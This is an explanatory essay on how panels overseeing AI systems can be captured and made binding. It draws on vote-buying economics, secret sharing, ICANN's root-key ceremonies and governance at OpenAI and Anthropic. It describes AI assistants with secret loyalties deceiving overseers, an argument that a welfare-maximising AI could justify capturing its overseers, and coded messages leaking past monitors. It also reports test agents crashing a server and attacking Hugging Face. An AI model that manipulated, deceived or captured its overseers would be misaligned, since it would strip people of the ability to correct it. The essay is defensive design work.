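Ana is better off by 1 if she approves, whatever her colleagues do. The others have the same offer, and so the same reason to accept, so all five approve. The plan would have passed even if any one of them had refused, so no vote is decisive and the buyer pays 5 in total. Each overseer ends up 99 worse off than if everyone had refused.

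The scheme works because one voter among five has little control over the result. If the plan is going to pass anyway, Ana loses 100 however she votes, and refusing only costs her the small payment. A single overseer always decides the result, so a buyer has to compensate that person for the whole loss. In this example, buying the panel's votes costs about a twentieth as much as buying one person's.

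Talking to one another does not help the overseers, because even if they all promised to refuse, each would still gain by breaking the promise. The buyer can also make the offers secretly, because Ana's best choice doesn't depend on whether her colleagues have received offers too.

However, the buyer must see how each member voted to know whose vote was decisive. The overseers must also believe the buyer would pay the 303 it would owe if exactly three of them approved. Dal Bó suggests that a large company could earn that trust by dealing with one committee after another over decades. An AI system that submits requests to the same panel every day could earn it much faster.

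#### How the voting rule changes the price

Such promises work under every voting rule except unanimity. When all five must approve, every vote is decisive if the plan passes, so the buyer has to pay everyone in full.

| Approvals needed | Buying a bad approval outright | Buying a bad approval with conditional promises to all five | Buying a wrongful block outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 303 | 5 | 303 |
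| 4 of 5 | 404 | 5 | 202 |
| 5 of 5 | 505 | 505 | 101 |

The last column assumes that each overseer would also lose 100 if the panel blocked a good plan. Unanimity protects best against bought approvals but worst against bought blocks, because a single member can block a plan. For example, a rival company could pay one overseer to hold up an urgent repair. Conditional promises would lower the price of a block to 5 under any of the three rules, but a buyer might still prefer to pay one overseer 101, because then only that overseer could reveal the deal.

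Dal Bó points out that requiring a supermajority, rather than unanimity, is enough to stop cheap approvals if some members would never take a bribe. If one of the five is incorruptible and the rule requires four approvals, the buyer needs all four of the others. Each of their votes is then decisive, and the price is 404. The company doesn't need to know which member is incorruptible.

#### Ordinary bribes can be cheap too

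A simple payment for approving is easier to explain than a promise that depends on whose vote is decisive, which few people would know how to word. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) shows that a buyer offering simple payments can still save a lot of money by bribing more people than it needs.

In their example, two of three committee members must approve a proposal. Each member's loss from it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only that member knows the figure. To be certain of winning by bribing only two members, the buyer must offer each of them 1, the largest possible loss, for a total of 2. Bribing all three costs only about 0.89. A smaller payment is enough because each member realises that the other two may both approve, in which case refusing would mean giving up the money without stopping the proposal.

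Their formula gives a similar result for five overseers whose losses range from 0 to 100. When three approvals are enough, buying three overseers costs 300, but bribing all five costs about 104. A single overseer would cost 100, so the other four add almost nothing to the price. Requiring four approvals raises the price of bribing all five to about 164, and requiring unanimity raises it to 500.

Real lobbying can also be cheap. Dal Bó cites American data in which interest groups received benefits worth around 10,000 times what they spent on influence, and offers his model as a possible explanation. The data can't show that anyone used such a scheme, since cheap influence could have many other causes. His basic model also leaves out rival buyers, who would bid up the price. But rivals can bid only if they know a bribe is on offer, and Dal Bó notes that even a small cost of entering the contest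 can keep them out.

### How can a panel make its votes harder to buy?

With a secret ballot, the buyer can't reward individual votes and can only promise to pay if the plan passes. It then has to offer three overseers 101 each, so the price returns to 303. The panel should keep the vote count secret as well as the names, because Dal Bó found that a buyer who knows how many people approved may still be able to win cheaply with a more complicated scheme. He thought this impractical in a general election because the buyer would have to advertise the offer to every voter, but telling five overseers would be easy.

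The drawback of secret voting is that nobody can hold individual members responsible. Suppose the company dismisses overseers who approve a bad plan, and each values the job at 50. If votes are open, the buyer has to cover this 50 for every vote it buys, decisive or not. Its cheapest option is to buy four votes, one more than it needs, so that no vote is decisive, which costs 204. If votes are secret, the company doesn't know whom to dismiss, so it replaces the whole panel after a bad approval. Each overseer then stands to lose 150 if the plan passes, and buying three votes costs 453.

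Secrecy is safer in this case because the overseers care more about the plan than about their jobs. If they cared far more about their jobs, open votes would be just as expensive to buy as secret ones, and open voting would let the company dismiss the members who approved bad plans and keep the honest ones. Dal Bó therefore recommends secrecy unless individual members face pressure that is strong and well informed. Few people can judge a plan of several thousand pages, so the pressure on an overseer may not be well informed.

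But other safeguards rely on a record of how each overseer voted. Auditors need it to detect drift, and members need it to expose a colleague who tells different people different things. The company could publish only the panel's decision and keep the individual votes under seal for the auditors. It would then have to watch the auditors more closely, because someone buying votes would pay for that record.

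Binding agreements among the overseers would also protect them. If they could sign a contract requiring anyone who approved the plan to pay a large sum to those who refused, the buyer would have to cover that penalty too. But overseers rarely know in advance which plans are bad, and the penalty would also discourage them from approving good ones. Dal Bó also notes that members who can set their own price could set it at what the plan is worth to the buyer, and then sell. The buyer could then no longer capture them cheaply, but they would profit from colluding.

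A panel could instead hold a secret vote, before the open vote on a plan, on whether the plan should need unanimous approval. Ana may be unable to stop a plan under majority rule, but if her secret vote brings in unanimity, the buyer can no longer buy her colleagues' votes for almost nothing. In the running example, a buyer can still win for about 100 if all five overseers must agree to require unanimity, but must pay about 300 if three must agree and 500 if any one of them can demand it. The last version is the most secure, but it gives every member a veto over every plan.

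### Overseers who side with those they oversee

The buyer in these examples is an outsider with money. The people or systems under oversight can also make a deal with an overseer, and they have the most to gain from a false report. Tirole (1985) studied this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, using an organisation with three levels. A worker makes parts, an engineer checks a sample of them for faults, and an owner pays both but can't judge quality directly.

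If the worker and the engineer can't make secret deals, the owner can pay the engineer a fixed salary, which leaves no reason to lie, and pay the worker less when the engineer reports many faults. But if they can make secret deals and a bad report costs the worker 100, the worker can give the engineer 50 to report fewer faults, and both are 50 better off than with an honest report. In Tirole's example, changing how the owner pays them doesn't help, because the two can always choose the report that brings them the most money in total and split it. So the owner learns nothing from the engineer and may as well not employ one.

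The hidden rewards are usually nonmonetary. An AI system could do careful work on an overseer's pet project, or help with a speech or a relative's medical problem, and become slightly less helpful each time the overseer refused it something. Neither side would have to mention a bargain. Tirole cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied an accounting agency in Paris and the state tobacco monopoly and found that it was very hard to get information about the workshops from foremen, because they usually sided with their workers.

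Tirole's result is less bleak when the owner can observe something else that depends on quality, such as customer complaints, and tie the engineer's pay to it. An AI company could likewise cut an overseer's bonus if an approved plan led to an accident. This might work for frequent, minor failures, but it would be little use against a disaster that happens once and can't be undone.

The model also helps explain why organisations rotate staff and set strict rules. Secret bargains are easier to keep when people expect to work together for years, which is a reason to move civil servants between posts. Abbink's bribery experiment also supports rotation. Strict rules help by limiting a supervisor's discretion, which leaves fewer favours to sell. For instance, the company could automatically reject any plan that would switch off its monitoring records, so that no overseer could trade an exception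 for a favour. But such a rule covers only dangers that somebody has foreseen.

#### Dividing what the overseers know

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, argue that splitting the work among several regulators can protect against capture even if all of them are selfish. Each regulator monitors only part of what a company does, which limits how much any of them can gain from a corrupt deal.

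As a simplified example, suppose an engineering team might have a flaw in its code that it wants to hide. Hiding it is worth 100 to the team if the rest of the plan is sound. If the plan also has a security flaw, hiding the code flaw is worth only 20, because the plan will probably go back for changes anyway. An overseer who checks everything knows which case applies and can sometimes demand nearly 100 to keep quiet. An overseer who has checked only the code doesn't know, and can't safely ask for more than 20. The company can therefore keep that overseer honest with a reward of just over 20 for reporting a flaw, compared with just over 100 for the overseer who checks everything.

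The benefit depends on overseers making only offers that the other side will accept in any circumstances. Laffont and Martimort found that, under this condition, the benefit holds for different preferences and orders of events. An overseer willing to risk a refusal might demand 100 and get it whenever the rest of the plan was sound. The overseers must also keep what they know from one another, since two who secretly shared it would bargain as well as one who saw everything.

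Another disadvantage of a single regulator is that interest groups can coordinate their influence more easily when they all deal with the same agency (Laffont and Martimort, *Transaction Costs, Institutional Design and the Separation of Powers*, 1998).

Dividing the information among the overseers also creates a weakness. If only one overseer checks the code, capturing that person is enough to hide any flaw in it, and the other four will vote honestly on incomplete information. The company could have two overseers check each part without telling either who the other is. Anyone trying to hide a flaw would then have to find and win over both, though each overseer would have more to read.

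### Mixed inspection teams

Overseers are less likely to collude if they come from groups that distrust one another. Shulman applied this idea to a treaty between rival states, each governed by copies of a different emulated person. The states send joint teams that include copies from both sides to check that neither is developing a forbidden technology. The inspectors run inside a program whose code anyone can read, which protects them from tampering, and they all see the same information from its sensors.

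Each inspector also has a separate way to warn the outside world that someone is breaking the treaty. This makes the inspectors' silence expensive to buy, because any one of them can expose a violation that all the others have agreed to hide. To keep a team of five quiet, the buyer has to win over every member. Under majority rule, a buyer can exploit the fact that no single vote matters, but here no inspector can reason that their own choice makes no difference.

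The same power lets any inspector raise a false alarm, and an inspector from a rival state may have a reason to. An alarm should therefore trigger an investigation or a short pause rather than a punishment, as with the emergency stops that one overseer can order.

Shulman would keep every message from the team short and public, so that inspectors can't easily send coded information to their own side. This reduces leaks but may not stop them. If an inspector can send one of 16 approved phrases every hour, the choice of phrase can carry 96 bits of hidden information a day, enough for a 12-character password. Shulman would also regularly return the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so that they forget any military secrets they have seen. Human inspectors can't be made to forget, which is one reason states are reluctant to let them in.

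An AI company could borrow parts of the design without using emulations. A government, a competing company and a consumer group could each nominate overseers, and any overseer could have a direct line to a regulator. To guard against collusion, the nominators would have to distrust one another on the issues where they might collude. Two rival companies may compete for customers and still agree that safety rules should be weaker. Two governments may distrust each other's armies but both want AI that helps them watch their own citizens.

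A buyer can also reward the nominators instead of the overseers. Dal Bó describes a government that wins a legislator's vote by funding projects in the legislator's district, so that its voters forgive or even welcome the decision. An AI company could offer a country a large data centre and let that country's officials put pressure on the overseer they nominated.

### Who chooses the members?

Someone who appoints a panel's members can capture it without bribing anyone. Suppose 30% of qualified candidates sincerely believe that the company's AI system should have fewer limits. A panel of five drawn by lottery would have a majority of such people about 16% of the time. If an executive who wants fewer limits chooses the members instead, and picks a like-minded candidate 80% of the time, the figure rises to 94%.

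Capture through appointments is hard to detect because nobody has to lie or break a rule. Every overseer may be honest, well qualified and stable in their values, so an auditor who looks for payments or changes in values will find neither. Secret ballots don't help, since the members vote as the executive wants without any reward. The auditor would have to study the appointments, for example by comparing the views of the people chosen with those of qualified candidates who were turned down.

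An appointer may also keep influencing overseers after choosing them. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews research on how the way regulators are selected affects their decisions, and on "revolving doors", the movement of people between a regulator and the industry it regulates. An overseer who hopes for a senior job at the company has a reason to please it even if nobody makes an offer. Banning overseers from taking such a job for several years would reduce the temptation but also deter some of the few people who understand the technology.

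The review also covers coercion. Threats can be cheaper than bribes because someone who can credibly threaten all five overseers may never have to carry out the threats. Protecting overseers and their families is therefore as much a part of the design as paying them.

### Capture through the overseers' tools

Someone can capture a group of amplified overseers through the AI they rely on, without targeting the people themselves. Ordinary committees don't have this weakness. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, explains how a small group or even one person could use AI to seize power illegally. It identifies three dangers, all relevant to an oversight panel.

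One way a group of overseers can be captured is through singular loyalty, meaning that an AI workforce obeys a single leader. Even dictators have always needed soldiers and officials who could refuse to cooperate, but a leader could replace these people with AI systems that don't refuse. Forethought imagines a company that replaces its senior engineers with an AI trained to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits too, but managers successfully argue that these would reduce productivity. The system later carries out legal orders that help prepare a coup. If an oversight panel's staff were such systems, they would obey the company's chief executive whenever the panel and the executive disagreed.

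An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve everyone while working for one person. A chief executive whose staff are already obedient AI systems could order them to build this loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on when it designed later ones. No other human would need to know. Forethought points out that researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their aims until they have a chance to act on them. It expects secret loyalties to be especially hard to detect when a company's technology is far ahead of its inspectors'.

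The remaining danger is exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Executives or officials could restrict the best systems to themselves, citing security or productivity, and use them for planning, persuasion or hacking. A panel of overseers with weaker AI assistants would then have to judge arguments that their much stronger system had prepared.

The risk from exclusive access to AI is also a reason not to rely on a lone amplified overseer. Someone whom AI has made far more capable than everyone else, and who needs nobody's agreement, is in an ideal position to attempt a coup. Sharing authority among several overseers makes a coup harder, but only if their AI tools don't all serve the same person.

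#### One hidden loyalty can defeat a whole panel

Suppose each of the five overseers has forty AI assistants, investigates plans separately and records a vote before meeting the others. All two hundred assistants are copies of one model that is secretly loyal to the company's chief executive. The assistants do excellent work for three years. Then a plan contains a clause that would give the executive sole control of the system's access keys. Every assistant describes the clause as routine maintenance. Each overseer asks different questions and gets consistent, reassuring answers, and all five approve the plan.

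A group of overseers can be captured through a shared model even if nobody bribes them and their values don't drift. Suppose each overseer has forty assistants, investigates separately and votes privately, but all the assistants run on the same model and report every flaw except those that benefit a particular executive. These safeguards give no protection, because every investigation passes through that model. Tests with planted flaws would probably miss the problem too, since the assistants would report any planted flaw that didn't benefit the executive.

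Using models from different makers helps much more with this danger than with ordinary mistakes. If each model has a 2% chance of a hidden loyalty to the executive, a panel that shares one model has a 2% chance of being deceived this way. If the overseers use five models and the loyalties are independent, the chance that three or more of them have compromised assistants is about 0.008%, or one in 13,000. The real chance is probably lower, because an overseer with a loyal assistant could show the clause to the others. But the loyalties might not be independent, since one government could pressure several makers, or one maker could train its model on the outputs of another maker's model.

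For a panel that checks an AI company, the company's own model is the most convenient assistant and often the most capable, but it is also the one that the company's leaders could most easily corrupt. The panel should therefore have at least some assistants that the company did not build and can't update.

Captured assistants can also break the secrecy of a ballot. An assistant that has worked with an overseer for months may see a draft of the overseer's vote, or predict the vote accurately from the overseer's questions. If it passes this on, a buyer again knows how each member voted and can offer the cheap conditional promises that secrecy was meant to prevent. Overseers would have to vote away from their assistants, which is easy for people in a meeting room but harder for an emulation, whose operator may be able to read its memory.

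Forethought recommends that AI developers examine their models, training data and training code for signs of secret loyalty. It also recommends that they adopt security that works against their own senior executives and share powerful capabilities with several independent groups. For governments, it recommends buying military AI from more than one supplier and ensuring that nobody directs enough of it to stage a coup. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. It argues that some would survive because no one person can cancel them, and that leaders may not try to seize power if they never see a clear opportunity. These arguments concern systems more capable than those of early 2025, and the report gives no measurements of how often secret loyalties occur or escape detection.

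### Would a well-meaning AI leave the overseers alone?

The AI system under oversight could also capture the panel on its own initiative. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that caring about everyone's welfare gives an AI little reason not to do this.

An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to weaken anyone who might stop it, because any veto could make the goal fail. If the goal is human welfare, killing people would defeat it, but capturing the few people who hold vetoes would not. Suppose the AI adds up the welfare of eight billion people, weighted equally. Even if capturing five overseers destroyed everything good in their lives, the total would fall by less than one part in a billion. Any plan that the AI expects to raise human welfare by more than that would seem to justify the capture. With a thousand times as many overseers, the loss would still be less than one part in a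 million, so harm to the overseers would do little to deter the AI even if the panel were much larger.

The argument depends on three conditions, and Clark accepts that each can fail. First, the AI must judge outcomes by adding up each person's welfare, so the argument doesn't apply to an AI whose goal forbids certain acts whatever the total. Second, the harm must fall only on the captured overseers, but capturing them could also damage public trust or expose millions of people to a bad decision. Third, the AI must see no value in being corrected, whether for errors in its goal or for mistakes in pursuing it. Clark says it is contested how often AI systems have goals this settled, and that nobody has tested whether they are this sure of their own competence. He also concedes that an incentive to capture overseers doesn't mean an AI will act on it.

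The condition about correction may be the most useful one for designers. An AI that thinks it could be wrong has a reason to want honest overseers, and that reason does not weaken as the population grows. Even if capturing the panel harmed no overseer, the AI would lose overseers who could tell it when it had made a mistake.

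## What makes a group's refusal binding?

An AI that values correction might not interfere with its overseers, but the people who run the company could still ignore them. Even if all five overseers refuse to let the AI system be moved to a new data centre, an engineer with the right passwords could move it overnight. The company's rules give the panel formal authority over the move, but the panel has practical power only if the move can't happen without its consent.

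A company can make a group's refusal binding by building its machines so that nothing runs without the overseers' keys. It can also write the group's power to refuse into contracts and share rights that a court will enforce. If both fail, a refusal may still hold because the people needed to carry out the order won't do it.

### Splitting a key among several people

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys, because every possible group of five needs its own lock, which none of its members can open but each of the other six scientists can. Even a panel of five that decides by majority would need ten locks and six keys per member.

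Shamir's method replaces all this with one number per person. The earlier example of renewing secrets used this method. The secret, 7, was the height of the line y = 7 + 3x at x = 0. The three holders' pieces were 10, 13 and 16, and any two holders could work out the line from their pieces. An AI company could split the key that decrypts its system's weights in the same way.

With ordinary numbers, the first holder's 10 could still give a hint, for instance if that holder knew the dealer liked small slopes. Shamir prevents this by counting as on a clock, returning to zero at a chosen prime number. With the prime 11, the three pieces become 10, 2 and 5. If the dealer picks the slope at random from 0 to 10, every secret from 0 to 10 is equally likely to someone with only one piece.

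The dealer uses a parabola to require three people, because it takes three points to determine one. In general, a threshold of k needs a polynomial of degree k − 1. If any three of five overseers can recover the key, the company can lose two pieces and still recover it, while a thief who steals two learns nothing about the key. A single overseer with one key can't have both protections, because spare copies protect against loss but give a thief more places to look.

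Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques electronically. Three executives insert their cards into a device, which reconstructs the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. An executive who wants to forge a cheque needs two accomplices. Shamir also suggested giving the president three pieces of the key, so that the president could sign alone. Giving one member of an oversight panel enough pieces to act alone would bring back the single overseer.

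The device is the weak point because it briefly holds the whole key. It contains no secret between uses, so anyone may inspect it then, but someone could alter it to keep a copy of the key. The overseers therefore need to check the device as well as guard their cards.

### The internet's root key

The best-known shared key protects the domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. *Inside the Room*, from ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, describes a chain of digital signatures that computers use to check that an address is genuine. The root key, at the top of the chain, signs a second key, which signs the data at the top level of the system. Someone who misused the root key could help send people to fake websites without their noticing.

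ICANN keeps the key in secure hardware at two sites, in California and Virginia. About four times a year, volunteers from around the world meet staff at one of the sites to use it. The *Trusted Community Representatives* list from IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the key, includes seven officers for each site, seven people who hold pieces of a recovery key, and twelve reserves. None of them may be directly affiliated with ICANN, the ICANN subsidiary that operates the key, or Verisign, which maintains the root data.

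Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), at least three of a site's seven officers must take part before the hardware will sign anything. If a disaster destroys the working equipment, five of the seven recovery holders can help restore the key from encrypted backups. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* sets a target of at least four officers at each ceremony, in case one can't perform the role.

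Each officer brings a physical key that opens a safe deposit box on the site, which contains a card that helps activate the hardware. Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which the policy publishes, so the protection comes from controlling the cards. Staff follow a step-by-step script while outside witnesses watch and a camera streams the event. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) provides the recordings, annotated script, software and logs for the latest ceremony, on 12 November 2026, so that anyone can check them.

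This works well because the act is narrow. Under the policy, ICANN can use the key only to sign the root's own set of keys or to prove that it still has the key. An officer has to decide only whether the right data went into the machine and the right signature came out, not whether the internet is being run wisely.

Each signature is also valid for at most 21 days, so the system needs a steady supply of new ones. An AI company could copy this by using chips that stop running a model unless they receive a new permit, signed by three of five overseers, every three weeks. To refuse, the overseers would only have to stop signing. This is a stronger position than having to catch a running system and switch it off, as long as stopping the model is safe.

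#### When the officers couldn't come

*Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) describes two emergencies that tested the arrangement. In February 2020, a safe at one site failed to open, although the combination was apparently correct. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, and the ceremony took place four days late.

Then the pandemic stopped officers from travelling. Davies, who manages the key for ICANN, asked for views on several options, including drilling open the officers' boxes. Staff had already done this to the boxes of two officers who were resigning. Sergey Myasoedov replied on a public mailing list that using the cards without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. Four of the seven officers eventually sent their credentials to stand-ins in Los Angeles. Everyone in the room worked for ICANN or its subsidiary, but the four officers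 watched by video and could interrupt.

They also signed nine months of material instead of the usual three. This was a sensible precaution, but it let ICANN operate for most of a year without asking the officers for anything. An oversight panel that signed nine months of permits in advance would likewise lose its power to refuse, unless it could cancel the permits.

The officers' practical power is therefore smaller than "three of seven" suggests. ICANN owns the buildings, and Davies notes that the sites can operate in a disaster without the minimum number of officers. But ICANN can't easily use the key without anyone finding out. Davies says the design mainly guards against undetected access, because ICANN can replace the key if it discovers a break-in.

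Replacing the key is possible but slow. ICANN published a new root key in January 2025 but did not switch to it until 11 October 2026, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. For an AI system, detection may come too late, because changing every key won't recover a dangerous model that someone has already decrypted and sent abroad.

#### What a shared key leaves open

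A shared key can guarantee that three overseers approved a particular file, but not that the file is safe. If the file is a plan of several thousand pages and all their assistants missed the same flaw, the hardware will still carry out the bad decision. A shared key doesn't solve the earlier problems of drift and shared mistakes.

A group's refusal also fails if someone can take the refused action without the key. An engineer might have kept a copy of the model from before the company encrypted it, or the AI system might have copied itself to a computer that doesn't check permits. Decrypting the model once may be enough to make such a copy. A company would therefore have to keep the decrypted model inside hardware that never releases it, and account for every earlier version. This is much harder than protecting the root key, a short string of numbers that rarely leaves its safe.

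### The OpenAI board in 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later, it agreed to take him back. Few boards of large companies have had so much formal power. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control of both. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board.

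The board had six members. According to a Wired article reposted by AIPressRoom, recent departures had left it evenly split between outsiders and executives (Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever). Sutskever sided with the outsiders. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article based on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, describes how Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired and that an announcement was about to go out.

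The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no details. It also removed Brockman as a director, and he resigned from the company. Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, tried to rehire both men, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft announced it would hire Altman.

Fortune (2023) reported that more than 700 of about 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Murati signed first, although she had previously complained to the board about Altman's management, and Sutskever also signed. The investors had little formal recourse but didn't need it, because the directors could keep control of OpenAI only by letting nearly everyone who made it valuable leave for Microsoft.

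#### Why did the board fail?

One explanation is poor legal advice, which witnesses alleged in 2026 during Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring. *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) reports that outside experts blamed poor governance instead. A better lawyer might have told the board to prepare a fuller explanation and line up a successor who would stay. But it's hard to see what advice could have changed the staff's options once Microsoft had offered them jobs.

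The board may also have had a good case that it failed to make. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that jurors in the same trial saw testimony from a former director who had voted to remove Altman because of what the director called a "toxic culture of lying". *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), a Futurism article, reports Murati's testimony that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. If employees had heard this in November 2023, some might have hesitated to sign. But Murati knew it and signed anyway, so better communication might not have been enough.

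A less common view is that the system worked. A handful of people made a drastic decision, wouldn't explain it, and had to give way when nearly everyone who understood the company objected. If an overseer had drifted and was trying to wreck a well-run company, we would want the staff to resist. But the staff's response didn't depend on whether the board was right, because they had little evidence either way. They also had careers and a great deal of money at stake.

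On any of these accounts, the board used the most disruptive power it had and gave people no time to get used to the idea. Dismissing a popular chief executive is a much harder test than delaying one model by a month, so the episode doesn't show that a small group can never make a refusal hold.

### How control of OpenAI works now

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. According to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the shares in the company that runs the business. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), these shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them.

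The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that this committee could require safety measures, including halting a model's release. The company's directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests on safety and security questions.

This power seems to have had some effect. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in 2026 that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up others. He said the company had not pushed back. These refusals are small compared with dismissing Altman, but they are the kind an oversight panel would need to make most often.

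Removing OpenAI's chief executive has become harder and now requires the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), which describes documents from the trial. If there were eight such directors, three could keep a chief executive whom the other five wanted to dismiss. The Foundation could try to replace those three, but nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026.

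One of them is Paul Christiano, whose proposals for amplifying overseers and making groups of them reliable appear throughout this subject. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and the safety committee, with a non-voting seat at the company's board meetings. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" and did not think the industry was on track to reduce it enough. He asked the world to judge OpenAI by results that outsiders can verify.

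Critics doubt that the committee knows enough to use its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed the restructuring, found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff to help its part-time members. The group's main example is the Hugging Face break-in. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's tests, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. The company resumed testing three days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

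Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about any of this. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation. The power to halt a release would not have stopped an attack that began during internal testing unless someone had told the committee about the danger. Not For Private Gain also calls for OpenAI to publish how it defines "safety and security" decisions. A committee can't refuse something if the company decides it is outside the committee's remit.

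### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, another AI company, announced a different arrangement in September 2023. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of Anthropic's directors. Under the original plan, that number would rise in stages until the Trust could elect a majority of the board. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

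The Trust therefore controls only who makes decisions. If its trustees think a model is too dangerous to release, they can't block the release directly. They can raise the matter with the directors they elected and replace them if necessary, but replacing them would probably take too long to stop a release planned for next week.

A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe for an experimental design and said the required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained power. It expected the trustees to agree to most changes in the Trust's rules.

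The first five trustees, including Christiano, came from policy research, charity and AI safety. He left in 2024 to work for the US government, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security research institute, joined in 2025. The Trust's main power is electing members of Anthropic's board. It elected Jay Kreps, a technology executive, in May 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, a year later. The Trust can therefore fill seats, but these appointments don't show what would happen if its directors wanted to stop something that Anthropic's founders and investors badly wanted to do.

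The writer Zach Stein-Perlman argued in 2024 that the Trust might be powerless, because Anthropic had not published how many shareholders it would take to overrule it. If the threshold was low, or if a few allies held most of the votes, the trustees' independence would matter little. One reply is that Amazon and Google, the largest corporate investors at the time, reportedly held no voting shares. Another is that a Trust that no one could overrule might do lasting damage if it made a mistake, which is also the reason for letting four overseers overturn a fifth's veto. Outsiders could assess both replies more easily if they could see the exact rules.

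The Trust also has the weakness that defeated OpenAI's board. Its shares would give its directors a strong case in court if executives defied them, but a court couldn't stop several hundred researchers from quitting. The directors would be more likely to keep the staff's support in a crisis if they had used their power in small ways from the start and explained their reasons.

### When people refuse to carry out orders

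OpenAI's employees had no formal power over the board, but they could stop it because the board needed them. Overseers can benefit when a chief executive depends on staff in the same way. If the chief executive ignores the panel's vote and orders the move to the new data centre, engineers still have to copy the files, change the permissions and keep quiet about it. One of them may refuse, work slowly or call a regulator.

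Governments depend on people in this way too. Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups warned of workforces loyal to a single leader, and its *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) applies the point to ordinary government. Officials and soldiers sometimes refuse or delay clearly unlawful orders. Several South Korean commanders did so during the constitutional crisis of 2024, and Forethought thinks this probably prevented a greater catastrophe. Even when no one openly refuses, the slowness of a large bureaucracy limits how far a leader can impose their will. Replacing these people with AI systems that obey every instruction would remove both obstacles.

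Replacing many people with copies of one model also makes refusal all-or-nothing. Suppose an unlawful order succeeds only if ten units all obey, and each has an independent 30% chance of refusing. The order succeeds less than 3% of the time. If copies of one AI model run all ten units, each still with a 30% chance of refusing but all making the same choice, the order succeeds 70% of the time. Soldiers influence one another, so the real difference would be smaller, but the first to refuse can make it easier for others.

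#### Can anything replace human refusal?

Forethought's most direct remedy is to train government AI systems to follow the law as well as their instructions. Someone would have to decide which laws count and how sure the AI must be that an order breaks one. An AI that refuses too readily could paralyse a legitimate government, much as a single veto can paralyse a panel. At a minimum, Forethought suggests that AI systems should not help undermine the constitutional order, but it admits that even this is hard to assess.

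This remedy also moves power to whoever trains the AI or can retrain it. A leader who can't persuade ten thousand soldiers may need to persuade only the few engineers who write the system's rules. The rules would need protection too, for instance a shared key that several independent bodies must use before anyone can change them.

Other proposals keep people involved at fewer points. Lawmakers could limit how much autonomous force one person may command, or require several people to authorise its use. They could also require governments to log what their AI systems do and have software report suspicious behaviour to a court or legislative committee. Whistleblowers in secret programmes could gain a clear right to speak to lawmakers.

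Forethought argues that AI systems should be easier to audit than people, because they reason in writing and automatically leave records. This is true only if someone keeps and reads the records. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors for checking models' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. In military and intelligence work, secrecy makes outside checks harder. AI companies often can't see how a government uses their models, because contracts may forbid them to keep the data.

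Forethought accepts that such rules could slow a government's adoption of AI and weaken it against foreign rivals, so it prefers safeguards that reduce capability only a little. It gives less attention to the possibility that the staff are wrong and the overseers right, as may have happened at OpenAI. If AI systems had done most of the company's work in 2023, a letter from the employees would have mattered much less. The result would have depended on whether those systems took instructions from the board or from Altman. A company that automates its staff could therefore make its overseers' refusals more binding by building systems that won't carry out an action the panel has validly refused. If the systems obeyed only the chief executive, the panel's refusals would have no effect.

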